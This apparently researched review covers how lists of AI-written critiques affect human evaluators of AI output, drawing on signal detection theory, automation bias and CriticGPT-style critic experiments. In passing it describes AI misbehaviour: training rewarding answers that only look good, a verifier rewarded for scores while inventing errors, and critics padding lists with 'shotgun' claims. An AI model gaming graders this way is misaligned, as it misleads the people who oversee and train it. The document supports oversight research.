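# How showing several AI critiques at once changes human evaluators' judgments

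## What happens when an evaluator is handed a list of AI objections

Developers of AI language models employ people to grade the models' answers, and use the grades to train new models and test finished ones. Because the answers have become longer and harder to check, some developers now give these evaluators critiques written by another AI. Each critique is a short objection that points to one supposed flaw. An evaluator may see one critique or several, and some of them may be wrong.

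*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example of the task. The evaluator reads a story about a quiet king who does every job himself. The story ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", which shows that the kingdom is inside a video game. A model has summarised the setting as a medieval kingdom with a good and active king, and beside the summary is a critique that it should mention the video game. This critique is valid, because it identifies a real flaw that matters. Suppose the evaluator also sees two more critiques. One, that the summary is wrong to call the king active, is spurious, since the narrator sees the king do whatever needs doing. The other, that the summary uses the word "king" four times in three sentences, is a nitpick, true but too minor to affect the grade. The evaluator has to judge all three critiques and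 then rate the summary.

Common training methods push a model towards answers that people rate highly, so when raters overlook a flaw, training rewards it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, warn that unreliable ratings can teach a model to produce answers that only look good. In their study, 475 crowdworkers checked the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Without AI help, they were right 75.1% of the time on average, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time on the same sentences.

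Researchers introduced critiques as one answer to the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to help people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided. Saunders and colleagues reason that checking a claimed bug in a program is easier than finding the bug, and a critique leaves the evaluator with only the checking to do. Labellers in their experiment found about 50% more flaws with critiques than without. The argument assumes that judging a critique is easier than judging the answer. This is somewhat less certain with a list, because the evaluator has to check each extra objection.

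### Measuring a judgment

An evaluator who must call each answer either flawed or sound can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| | Evaluator calls it flawed | Evaluator calls it sound |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is flawed | Hit | Miss |
| Answer is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed answers that the evaluator calls flawed. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound answers that the evaluator calls flawed. Both rates depend on two things at once: how well the evaluator tells flawed answers from sound ones (sensitivity), and how ready the evaluator is to call any answer flawed (response bias). Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates the two. In this theory each answer leaves the evaluator with an impression of how bad it is, and the evaluator objects when the impression passes some threshold.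 Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. It gives the point that has that proportion of the curve to its left, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, while z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the evaluator cannot tell flawed answers from sound ones at all, and larger values mean better discrimination. A c of 0 means no leaning either way. A negative c means a readiness to call answers flawed and a positive c a reluctance to do so. (Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula, which reverses this reading.)

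Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, works through two people's scores on a memory test, which can also stand for the judgments of two evaluators. Evaluator A flags 84% of the flawed answers and 16% of the sound ones, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. Evaluator B flags 98% of the flawed answers and 50% of the sound ones. Since z(0.98) is about 2, d′ is again 2, but c is now −1. On equal numbers of flawed and sound answers, A is right 84% of the time and B only 74%, even though they discriminate equally well, because B objects more readily.

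Suppose A and B are the same person before and after seeing a list of critiques. A study that counted only the flaws caught would report an improvement from 84% to 98%, even though the critiques had only made the evaluator harsher. Shifts like this are common outside AI. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work on juries in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they could tell guilty from innocent defendants.

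d′ is independent of response bias only if evaluators' impressions of flawed and sound answers both follow bell curves of equal width. Also, rates of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite z, and such rates occur easily when each evaluator rates only a few answers. A common remedy is to add 0.5 each to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the numbers of flawed and sound answers, before computing the rates.

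The list of critiques needs its own measures. Recall is the share of an answer's real flaws that the critiques catch, and precision is the share of the critiques that are valid. Suppose an answer has four serious flaws and the model lists six critiques. If three critiques identify different real flaws, two are spurious and one is a nitpick, recall is 75% and precision is 50%. A longer list can raise recall but usually lowers precision.

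Precision is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, which for a critique model is the share of sound answers it wrongly flags. If a model writes one critique for every answer, and 90 out of 100 answers are flawed and receive valid critiques, its precision is 90%. But it has also flagged all ten sound answers, so its false-alarm rate is 100%. Saunders and colleagues also made their model critique every answer, even perfect ones, and used separate scores to estimate whether the answer had a flaw and whether the critique was good.

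### How people misjudge machine advice

Most of the names for these errors predate language models. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. The idea comes from aviation research, where Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and others studied it in the 1990s. They distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary information.

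*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students at a simple flight simulator. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right. They underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Over all 100 events, the aid still helped, with an average of 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68 without it.

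In a second experiment, Skitka tested ways to reduce these errors. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did printing "Verify" beside each instruction. Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

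These participants were students watching gauges, which is different from reading an argument about a summary. If the pattern carries over, evaluators given a list of critiques would accept some spurious ones and stop looking for flaws that the list leaves out.

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions, at least in medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

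Anchoring happens when the first value or opinion people see pulls their later judgment towards it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw it stop at 65 answered 45%, and those who saw it stop at 10 answered 25%. A critique, unlike the wheel, is relevant to the question, so some influence from it is reasonable. But a severe objection at the top of a list may bias how evaluators read everything below it.

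Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to warnings because there are too many of them or the same ones keep returning. An everyday example is taking the battery out of a smoke alarm because it goes off whenever you make toast. The term derives from "alarm fatigue", which Pharmaceutical Press describes as a familiar problem in aviation, nuclear power and emergency care. The best-known cases come from hospitals. AHRQ's *Alert fatigue*, a primer from a US health agency, reports 187 warnings per patient per day in one hospital's intensive care units. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. The review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025) found that most publications attribute it to the number of alarms, and that some also cite frequent false alarms. The difference matters for critiques because even a long list of valid objections will wear evaluators out if the cause is the number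 of alarms, whereas only spurious objections will if the cause is false alarms.

Over-reliance and under-reliance describe results, whatever their cause. Over-reliance is following the machine when it is wrong, and so doing worse than one would have done alone, as when a writer lets a spell-checker change a correctly spelled surname. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring the machine when it is right, as when a walker gets soaked after dismissing today's forecast because yesterday's was wrong. Jain and colleagues trace both terms to work on automation by Parasuraman and Riley (1997) and by Lee and See (2004), who describe appropriate reliance as trust that matches what the system can do.

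Automation bias leads people to accept spurious critiques, which produces false alarms, while alert fatigue leads them to dismiss valid ones, which produces misses. Both could affect the same person, and average harshness would then not reveal the loss of accuracy. If an evaluator's hit rate fell from 84% to 70% while the false-alarm rate rose from 16% to 30%, c (response bias) would stay at 0 and d′ (sensitivity) would drop from 2 to about 1.

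It is uncertain how often any of this happens with AI critiques. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that researchers have studied automation bias widely in other work with computers but rarely in scalable oversight.

### Do people and AI judge better together?

A broader set of experiments compares people working with an AI to people alone and to the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI help did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

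People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection shows both patterns with the same interface. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, this is a problem for scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks that people judge poorly.

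The kind of task mattered too. The losses appeared in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In tasks where people created something open-ended, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19) but could have been due to chance. Rating an answer resembles a decision task, while writing out its flaws is closer to creation, so the same critiques might help people more with describing flaws than with rating.

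The average should be read with caution because results varied enormously between experiments and, as Recchia and colleagues point out, the overall loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the loss again in *AutoAnalysis*, which used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI. By 26 October 2026 it had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

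The two analyses disagree about explanations, the feature closest to a critique. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, they were associated with larger gains over people alone, though Vaccaro and colleagues call that comparison exploratory. Neither analysis isolates the effect of critiques, whether shown singly or in lists. Another paper, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), argues that experiments should include and test human learning, because people who do not learn how the AI performs cannot adapt how they work with it. Professional evaluators, who rate answers week after week, may have more chance to learn than participants in a single session.

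### Three views of what to show

Researchers and designers can draw at least three conclusions from this. One is that they should show evaluators many critiques. The argument is that an evaluator can quickly check and discard a bad objection but may never find a flaw that nobody pointed out, so recall matters most.

Others would show only the few critiques most likely to be valid. They prioritize precision because each spurious objection takes time to refute and may mislead the evaluator or take attention away from a valid one.

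The remaining view is that evaluators should see evidence, or arguments on both sides, instead of objections, which tell them what to conclude. Jain and colleagues found that people over-relied on an AI when shown its labels, explanations and confidence scores, and did so less when shown search results and quoted evidence. Recchia and colleagues found that arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

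Experiments could settle much of the disagreement. They could test whether lengthening a list from one critique to ten raises evaluators' sensitivity (d′) or only lowers their response criterion (c). They could also test whether an objection carries more weight at the top of the list than at the bottom, whether it carries more weight when it arrives before the evaluator has formed an opinion, and whether evaluators who have seen a run of spurious critiques check the next one more carefully or stop reading. Few studies have directly varied the number, order or false-alarm rate of AI critiques, so much of the evidence comes from medicine, code review, academic peer review and the psychology of advice.

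## The case for showing many critiques

If a missing critique costs much more than a bad one, as supporters of long lists believe, the model should list every flaw it suspects. Simple arithmetic shows how much a longer list could add. Suppose that each critique a model writes has a 20% chance of naming a particular flaw, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n critiques names the flaw is then

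1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

which is 20% for one critique, 59% for four and 83% for eight. The same formula gives the cost. If an evaluator wrongly accepts 10% of spurious critiques, a list with four of them has a 34% chance of getting at least one past the evaluator. The argument therefore needs two things to be true: extra critiques must keep naming new flaws, and evaluators must be good at rejecting spurious ones.

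Saunders and colleagues defend the second point with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much work problems take to solve. Some problems, such as sudokus, are slow to solve but quick to check. The analogy treats the evaluator as a computer with limited time and the model as one with unlimited time. The evaluator cannot search an answer for every possible flaw but can check a flaw that the model points out. An answer is then good if no model can produce a critique of it that the evaluator would recognise as valid. One failed critique is weak evidence that an answer meets this standard, and many are better evidence.

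The analogy does not fit every task. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking how to solve climate change. Judging an answer may raise complex economic questions, which may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change. An objection that a plan would cost too much could be about as hard to judge as the plan itself.

### Eight critiques of a summary

In their main experiment in 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked contractors at OpenAI to write as many different critiques of a summary as they could. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage of up to nearly 3,000 words. Some contractors worked unaided. Others saw critiques from a model, which wrote eight per summary, each at a different "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. The interface removed duplicates, sorted the rest by helpfulness score and displayed the scores. Each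 score was the model's estimate of how likely a person was to find the critique valid and helpful. Contractors could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied.

Unaided labellers found something to criticise in 54% of model-written summaries, and assisted labellers in 78%. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but assisted labellers also found more that were major or critical. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale, though lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Assistance had little effect on how long labellers took.

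A weakness of these results is that labellers may have accepted spurious critiques. To check, Saunders and colleagues used summaries that other labellers had written to mislead, usually with one planted flaw. Unaided labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time and assisted labellers 45%. The writers of those summaries judged 73% of the critiques from unaided labellers to be valid and 71% of those from assisted labellers, so the longer lists hardly lowered the quality of the critiques.

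The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Together with the percentages, this implies that invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.23 to about 0.39 per summary. Someone who cares mostly about serious flaws would probably accept that trade.

However, the check covered only misleading summaries, which all had a real flaw to find, so it could not measure how often false alarms occur, when an assisted labeller accepts a spurious critique of a sound summary. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. They had also trained the model on critiques from the same pool of labellers, so these labellers probably already knew how to judge the kinds of objections it raised.

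The main experiment compared only zero critiques with eight. An earlier trial also included four:

| Critiques shown | Critiques found per summary | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| Four | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| Eight | 1.31 | 6.26 |

The first four critiques added 0.32 to the total and the next four added 0.25. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether the benefit was starting to shrink. Saunders and colleagues report no validity check for this trial, so some of the additional critiques may have been spurious.

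The researchers also had people rate the validity and severity of critiques of competing summaries, then picked the summary whose worst critique was least severe. This method picked better summaries when people had rated eight critiques of each summary than when they had rated only the one the model scored as most helpful. That counts against showing only the top-scoring critique, at least with the scores available in 2022. But the researchers used a fixed rule to make the final choice, so the comparison doesn't show how well people weigh several critiques themselves.

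Results were weaker on a different task, in which labellers had to say which of several answers was better. Critiques written by people made the labellers significantly more accurate, as measured against the combined judgment of five unaided people. Critiques written by the model produced only a small improvement that could have been noise, and the researchers dropped the task.

### CriticGPT and the length of the list

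Two years later, another group at OpenAI applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them, then rated the model's attempts to find them. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write what the reward model scored highly. The paper uses "critique" for a whole list of comments. Each comment refers to a quoted piece of code, so it corresponds to a single critique as defined earlier.

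Contractors who worked with CriticGPT received a review form pre-filled with its comments. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each task. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, but less often reworded them or added their own. Supporters of long lists would hope to see such deletions, although a pre-filled form may also anchor evaluators' judgments.

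The more claims a list made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug. Longer lists also contained more nitpicks and more "hallucinated" bugs, which do not exist. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues developed a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search:

1. The program begins the list with the marker that opens a quotation. This forces CriticGPT to quote a piece of the code and comment on it. The program generates four versions.
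2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the signal that ends each list and adds another opening marker, so CriticGPT has to make a further comment. It generates four continuations of each list, which makes eight, and again keeps the best two.
4. The program repeats the third step twice more. By the end it has produced 28 lists of various lengths.
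5. From all 28, the program chooses the list with the highest value of

score = reward + bonus × number of highlighted passages

The reward is the reward model's score for the whole list, and the developer chooses the bonus added for each highlighted passage. Suppose one list has three highlights and a reward of 2.0, and another has five highlights and a reward of 1.5. With a bonus of 0.1, the shorter list has the higher total, 2.3 to 2.0, but with a bonus of 0.5, the longer one does, 4.0 to 3.5. McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, which gave lists with an average of two, three, four and five highlights. For most of their results, they used the bonus that gave an average of four. A developer can change the bonus without retraining the model.

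They then compared contractors alone, CriticGPT alone and teams of the two, on code with bugs that contractors had found in ordinary work. The teams missed far fewer serious problems than contractors alone and about as many as CriticGPT alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's but more than those of unaided contractors, so people removed some of the bad comments and let others through. For the same coverage of serious problems, the teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone, however long its list was.

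This filtering did not clearly make the reviews more popular. Other contractors, who did not know where each review came from, preferred the teams' reviews to unaided ones in 60.4% of comparisons, and CriticGPT's own reviews to unaided ones in 62.8%. The difference is within the margin of error.

McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance between missed bugs and invented ones is best for annotators. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings at each list length and train a model on each set, which was too expensive. Instead, they assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data.

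### The "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". The answers came from ordinary ChatGPT training data, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

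The 24% refers only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, whereas the 6% seems to refer to "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures don't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding flaws. Suppose unaided contractors would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. If CriticGPT flags 250 of those answers, including all 60, contractors would mark down 24% of the flagged answers even if nobody read the critiques.

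Suggestion could also have raised the figure, because a contractor who reads a confident objection may mark down a sound answer. Some of the difference probably comes from contractors detecting real flaws, but the comparison cannot show how much. Researchers could separate the effects by giving the flagged answers to other contractors without the critiques, and by mixing in sound answers with spurious critiques attached.

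An AI critic can still help by showing people where to look, whether or not its explanation persuades them. *ACT as Human*, a 2025 paper on data labelling, tested this with questions about medical images, of which GPT-4o had labelled about 70% correctly. People had time to recheck about 30% of the labels. They caught 85 errors when they rechecked a random sample, and 160 when they rechecked labels that GPT-4o had flagged as likely errors. After the corrections, 78.9% of all the labels were right with random sampling and 86.9% with GPT-4o's selection.

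Critiques did not help significantly in another experiment by McAleese and colleagues, apparently because the critic could not find the bugs either. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Each solution came with one critique from an early model that did not use the search, so more or better critiques might have helped. But if a model cannot detect a flaw at all, asking it for more critiques will not help much.

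### Is a critique easier to judge than an answer?

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the premise that judging a critique is easier than judging an answer, which none of the experiments above did. It used 32 graduates and five multiple-choice tests of 64 questions each. At the first level, people answered the questions. At the second, they saw two earlier answers with the reasoning behind them, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the third, they saw two answers and two critiques, then gave their own answer.

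Someone at the third level draws on more work than someone answering alone, so they might do better for that reason only. Wen and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a majority vote among second-level critics would be right for roughly the same total effort. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Answering alone | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques | Vote among critics, similar effort |
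|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at each level on every test. People also became more confident, and on four of the five tests they were faster at judging critiques than at answering alone. In Chinese reading, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes to 10.3. This fits the premise, but judging critiques was only slightly better than a vote. One question is worth about 1.6 percentage points, so the advantage was less than one question on three of the five tests and more than two only in mathematics.

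Wen and colleagues then replaced the earlier human work with that of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, on harder tests where the AI usually did better than the participants:

| Test and model | Answering alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
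| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

The big improvement comes from seeing the AI's answers, and people could achieve much of it by copying an AI that was better than they were. Moving from answers to critiques made people more accurate in three of four cases, by 1.6 to 7.8 points. Going one level further made them less accurate in three cases and more accurate in one. Comparing people with the critiques they read is a fairer test of human judgment. People were more accurate than the critiques by 5.5 to 8.6 points in three cases and less accurate by 1.6 points in the fourth.

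These critiques also differed from those in a typical list because each was a complete analysis that ended in an answer, and its author was free to agree with what came before. Evaluators who read only six objections to an answer have less information. The experiments therefore support a fairly mild form of the premise: people can often judge a critique at least as well as an answer, and sometimes faster.

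Stronger support comes from mathematics, where a critic can often prove that an error exists. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models on problems whose full solutions people may be unable to check. A model that criticises a solution must supply a "witness", such as a counterexample to a claimed result or a failing test case, that demonstrates the error and that a judge can verify by reading only part of the solution. A solution counts as correct if no critic produces a witness that the judges accept. AI judges decide the clear cases, and people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decide the rest.

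Marro and colleagues treated GPT-5.4's verdicts as correct. GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's critiques, while the share of each model's solutions that were correct ranged from 16% to 99%. Models that were poor at solving the problems could still point out errors reliably. Weak models could also serve as judges. When GPT-3.5 and other models replaced the human judges, the rankings of the eight competitors hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. But this is only indirect evidence about people, because the judges were AI models and rankings can stay the same even when many individual verdicts change.

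Marro and colleagues warn against using the method where witnesses are scarce, as in subjective evaluation. The 2022 summaries are a mixed case because an evaluator can check an invented fact against one sentence of the passage, but whether a summary omits something important is partly a matter of taste.

Under the rules set by Marro and colleagues, a critic wins if the judges accept a single serious error from its list, so it has a reason to make as many claims as possible in case one is right. To counter this, judges may reject such "shotgun" critiques for having too many claims, although no model in the experiment produced one.

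### Generating many critiques and filtering them by machine

More recent systems often generate many critiques and discard some of them automatically. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs. To help human annotators, the researchers had an AI verifier analyse each proof several times and gave the annotators the errors it suspected. They concluded that running more analyses made the verifier more likely to catch a real error, and that reviewing a suspected error was easier than finding one from scratch. The case for showing long lists of critiques rests on these two assumptions, but the paper gives no measurements of how well the annotators did.

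They had already run into spurious critiques. They rewarded their first verifier for giving each proof the same score as human experts did, so it could get full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if it invented the errors it reported. They trained a second model to check whether the reported errors existed and justified the score. After they added its verdicts to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the second model itself measured that quality.

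Later, Shao and colleagues automated the whole process. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and whenever it reported an error, the system ran several further checks and used a vote to decide whether the error was real. A proof received a low score only if the vote confirmed enough of the analyses that gave that score. If the vote confirmed none of the reported errors, the proof counted as correct. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely.

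*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a similar system for Olympiad problems. The system deletes mistaken objections from the verifier's report and accepts a solution only if the verifier passes it five times in a row. The paper gives no figures for how often the verifier is wrong.

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that critiques are independent, but those from AI models tend to overlap, which makes each additional critique less useful. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. Criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer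 had mentioned, so one AI reviewer could add a good deal to human reviews, though a second would add less. Eight critiques from a single model, as in the 2022 experiment, would probably overlap even more.

Discarding critiques is also more work when more of them are spurious. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested AI code review on 1,000 proposed changes to Python projects, half of which needed no correction. With a simple prompt, three models from 2025 found on average 20% of the problems developers later fixed, and only 9% of their comments matched such a problem. The low recall is a reason to ask for more comments, but the low precision means a reviewer would read about ten unmatched comments for every useful one. A reviewer who wrongly accepted one spurious comment in ten would end up with about as many false problems as real ones. The true precision was probably somewhat higher, because the benchmark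 also counts a valid comment as wrong if no developer acted on it.

Filtering critiques, even perfectly, cannot recover a flaw that all of them missed. *Counsel* (2026), a collection of human judgments on AI critiques of AI agents, has this limitation by design. To save labour, its annotators reviewed only records in which an AI judge had flagged at least one error, because checking the others would have meant evaluating them from scratch. The paper acknowledges that this favours precision over recall. Working only through a list of critiques has the same effect, however long the list is. Some flaws may never be listed, because a model can sometimes tell that an answer is poor without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues found this gap in their summarisation task, and it was about the same size in their largest models as in their smallest.

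## The case for showing a few well-supported critiques

A critique helps only if the evaluator reads it carefully. Supporters of short lists argue that spurious critiques waste evaluators' time and make them trust later critiques less. As a hypothetical example, suppose a long list names 80% of the serious flaws, but evaluators tired of false alarms read only half of it carefully. They then learn of 40% of the flaws. If a shorter list names 50% of the flaws and evaluators read 90% of it carefully, they learn of 45%. The long list would do better if evaluators read 60% of it carefully, so the argument depends on how quickly attention falls as false alarms accumulate.

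### What Google learned from bug-finding tools

Programmers faced this problem long before language models. Static analysis tools scan code, without running it, for patterns that often indicate a bug, and they can produce thousands of warnings. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes three failed attempts to get the company's engineers to use one such tool, FindBugs. In 2006, a team put the warnings on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%, because many of the bugs were real but unimportant. The team then posted warnings as comments during code review, when engineers check each other's changes. Google ended this in 2011, partly because users had lost confidence in the tool after seeing false positives, and partly because colleagues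 with different personal settings saw different warnings.

Google then limited how often a check could produce an "effective false positive", a warning after which the developer took no positive action, even if the warning was correct. Checks that stopped a program from compiling could have no effective false positives, while those that only commented during code review had to stay below 10%. Engineers could click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each comment. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for a check went above 10%, the team disabled the check until its author improved it. The 10% limit began as a somewhat arbitrary choice, though it seemed to satisfy developers and matched the cutoff at other companies.

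Some of these false positives were correct warnings that were badly explained. One check flagged calls that passed the wrong number of arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week an engineer reported the check as mistaken, but each time the engineer had used a placeholder that the function did not accept. The reports stopped when the team rewrote the message to name the only placeholder that worked. A filter for precision would have kept these valid warnings, but they were useless until readers could see why they were right.

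### OpenAI's code reviewer

The main example with AI critiques comes from OpenAI. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that the company trained as part of its coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The reviewer examines pull requests (proposed changes to a program) and comments on suspected bugs. With CriticGPT, OpenAI had not determined the best balance between missed and invented bugs. This time the researchers deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because they expected developers to bypass a slow or noisy tool.

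In tests of the trade-off between precision and recall, the instructions ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Asking for more findings raised recall and lowered precision. But a better reviewer could improve both. GPT-5.1-Codex had higher precision and recall than GPT-5, and GPT-5 caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms when it could read the whole code repository and run the code.

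The researchers also had people judge the comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, given only the proposed change, found many high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. Comments from GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained to be more selective, were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant.

In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that the judges, though very experienced software engineers, found it hard to tell whether a comment was right about code they did not maintain. Several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found only after an hour's work that it was right. This difficulty weakens the case for long lists, which assumes that people can quickly tell valid critiques from spurious ones. It also makes the human evaluation less reliable, because the evaluation depended on the same kind of judgment.

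By late 2025, the reviewer was checking every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories and more than 100,000 external ones a day. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, often with help from Codex. The rate was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people. More than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive.

These figures show that many developers found the comments worth acting on, but they are weaker evidence that the comments were correct. Few people leave reactions. *HalluJudge* (2026), a study of an AI reviewer at the software company Atlassian, cites earlier work in which only about 5% of comments received explicit feedback. A code change also does not prove that the author fixed the flaw. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, tested a rule that treats a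 comment as resolved once the lines it refers to have changed. In small Python programs made for the test, the rule marked the comment as resolved in 72.9% of the versions that still contained the flaw, though the rate in real projects could be very different.

Most of the 47.3% of comments that led to no code change would count as effective false positives under Google's definition, putting the rate far above Google's 10% limit. Either OpenAI's developers tolerate more false positives than Google's did, or they get more from the correct comments. Trębacz and colleagues do not report a trial that gave some developers longer lists, so their results cannot show that a short list catches more bugs in practice.

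Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Trębacz said in the talk that some people had already started to rely on the reviewer this way, though it was not yet a prominent problem. A preference for precision probably increases the risk, because it produces more reviews with no comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote. When it leaves no comment, a developer cannot tell whether it found nothing or suspected a bug but was not sure enough to report it. Students in Skitka's flight simulator made a similar mistake when they missed events that their automated aid had not announced. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer pull requests now need bug fixes after merging, but they give no figures.

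For automated checks that score a model's code during training, they put recall ahead of precision and accept some false alarms, since nobody has to read them. Evaluators who grade AI answers fall between automated checks and developers. Their grades may be used for training, but like developers, they have limited attention. Many also cannot switch the critic off, so they will probably skim its critiques if they stop trusting it.

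### When is a critique worth showing?

Trębacz and colleagues wanted each comment's expected benefit to outweigh the cost of checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm. The same reasoning gives a threshold for showing a single critique. Let

- p be the chance that the critique is valid,
- B the gain if it is,
- C the cost of checking it,
- a the chance that the evaluator accepts it if it is spurious, and
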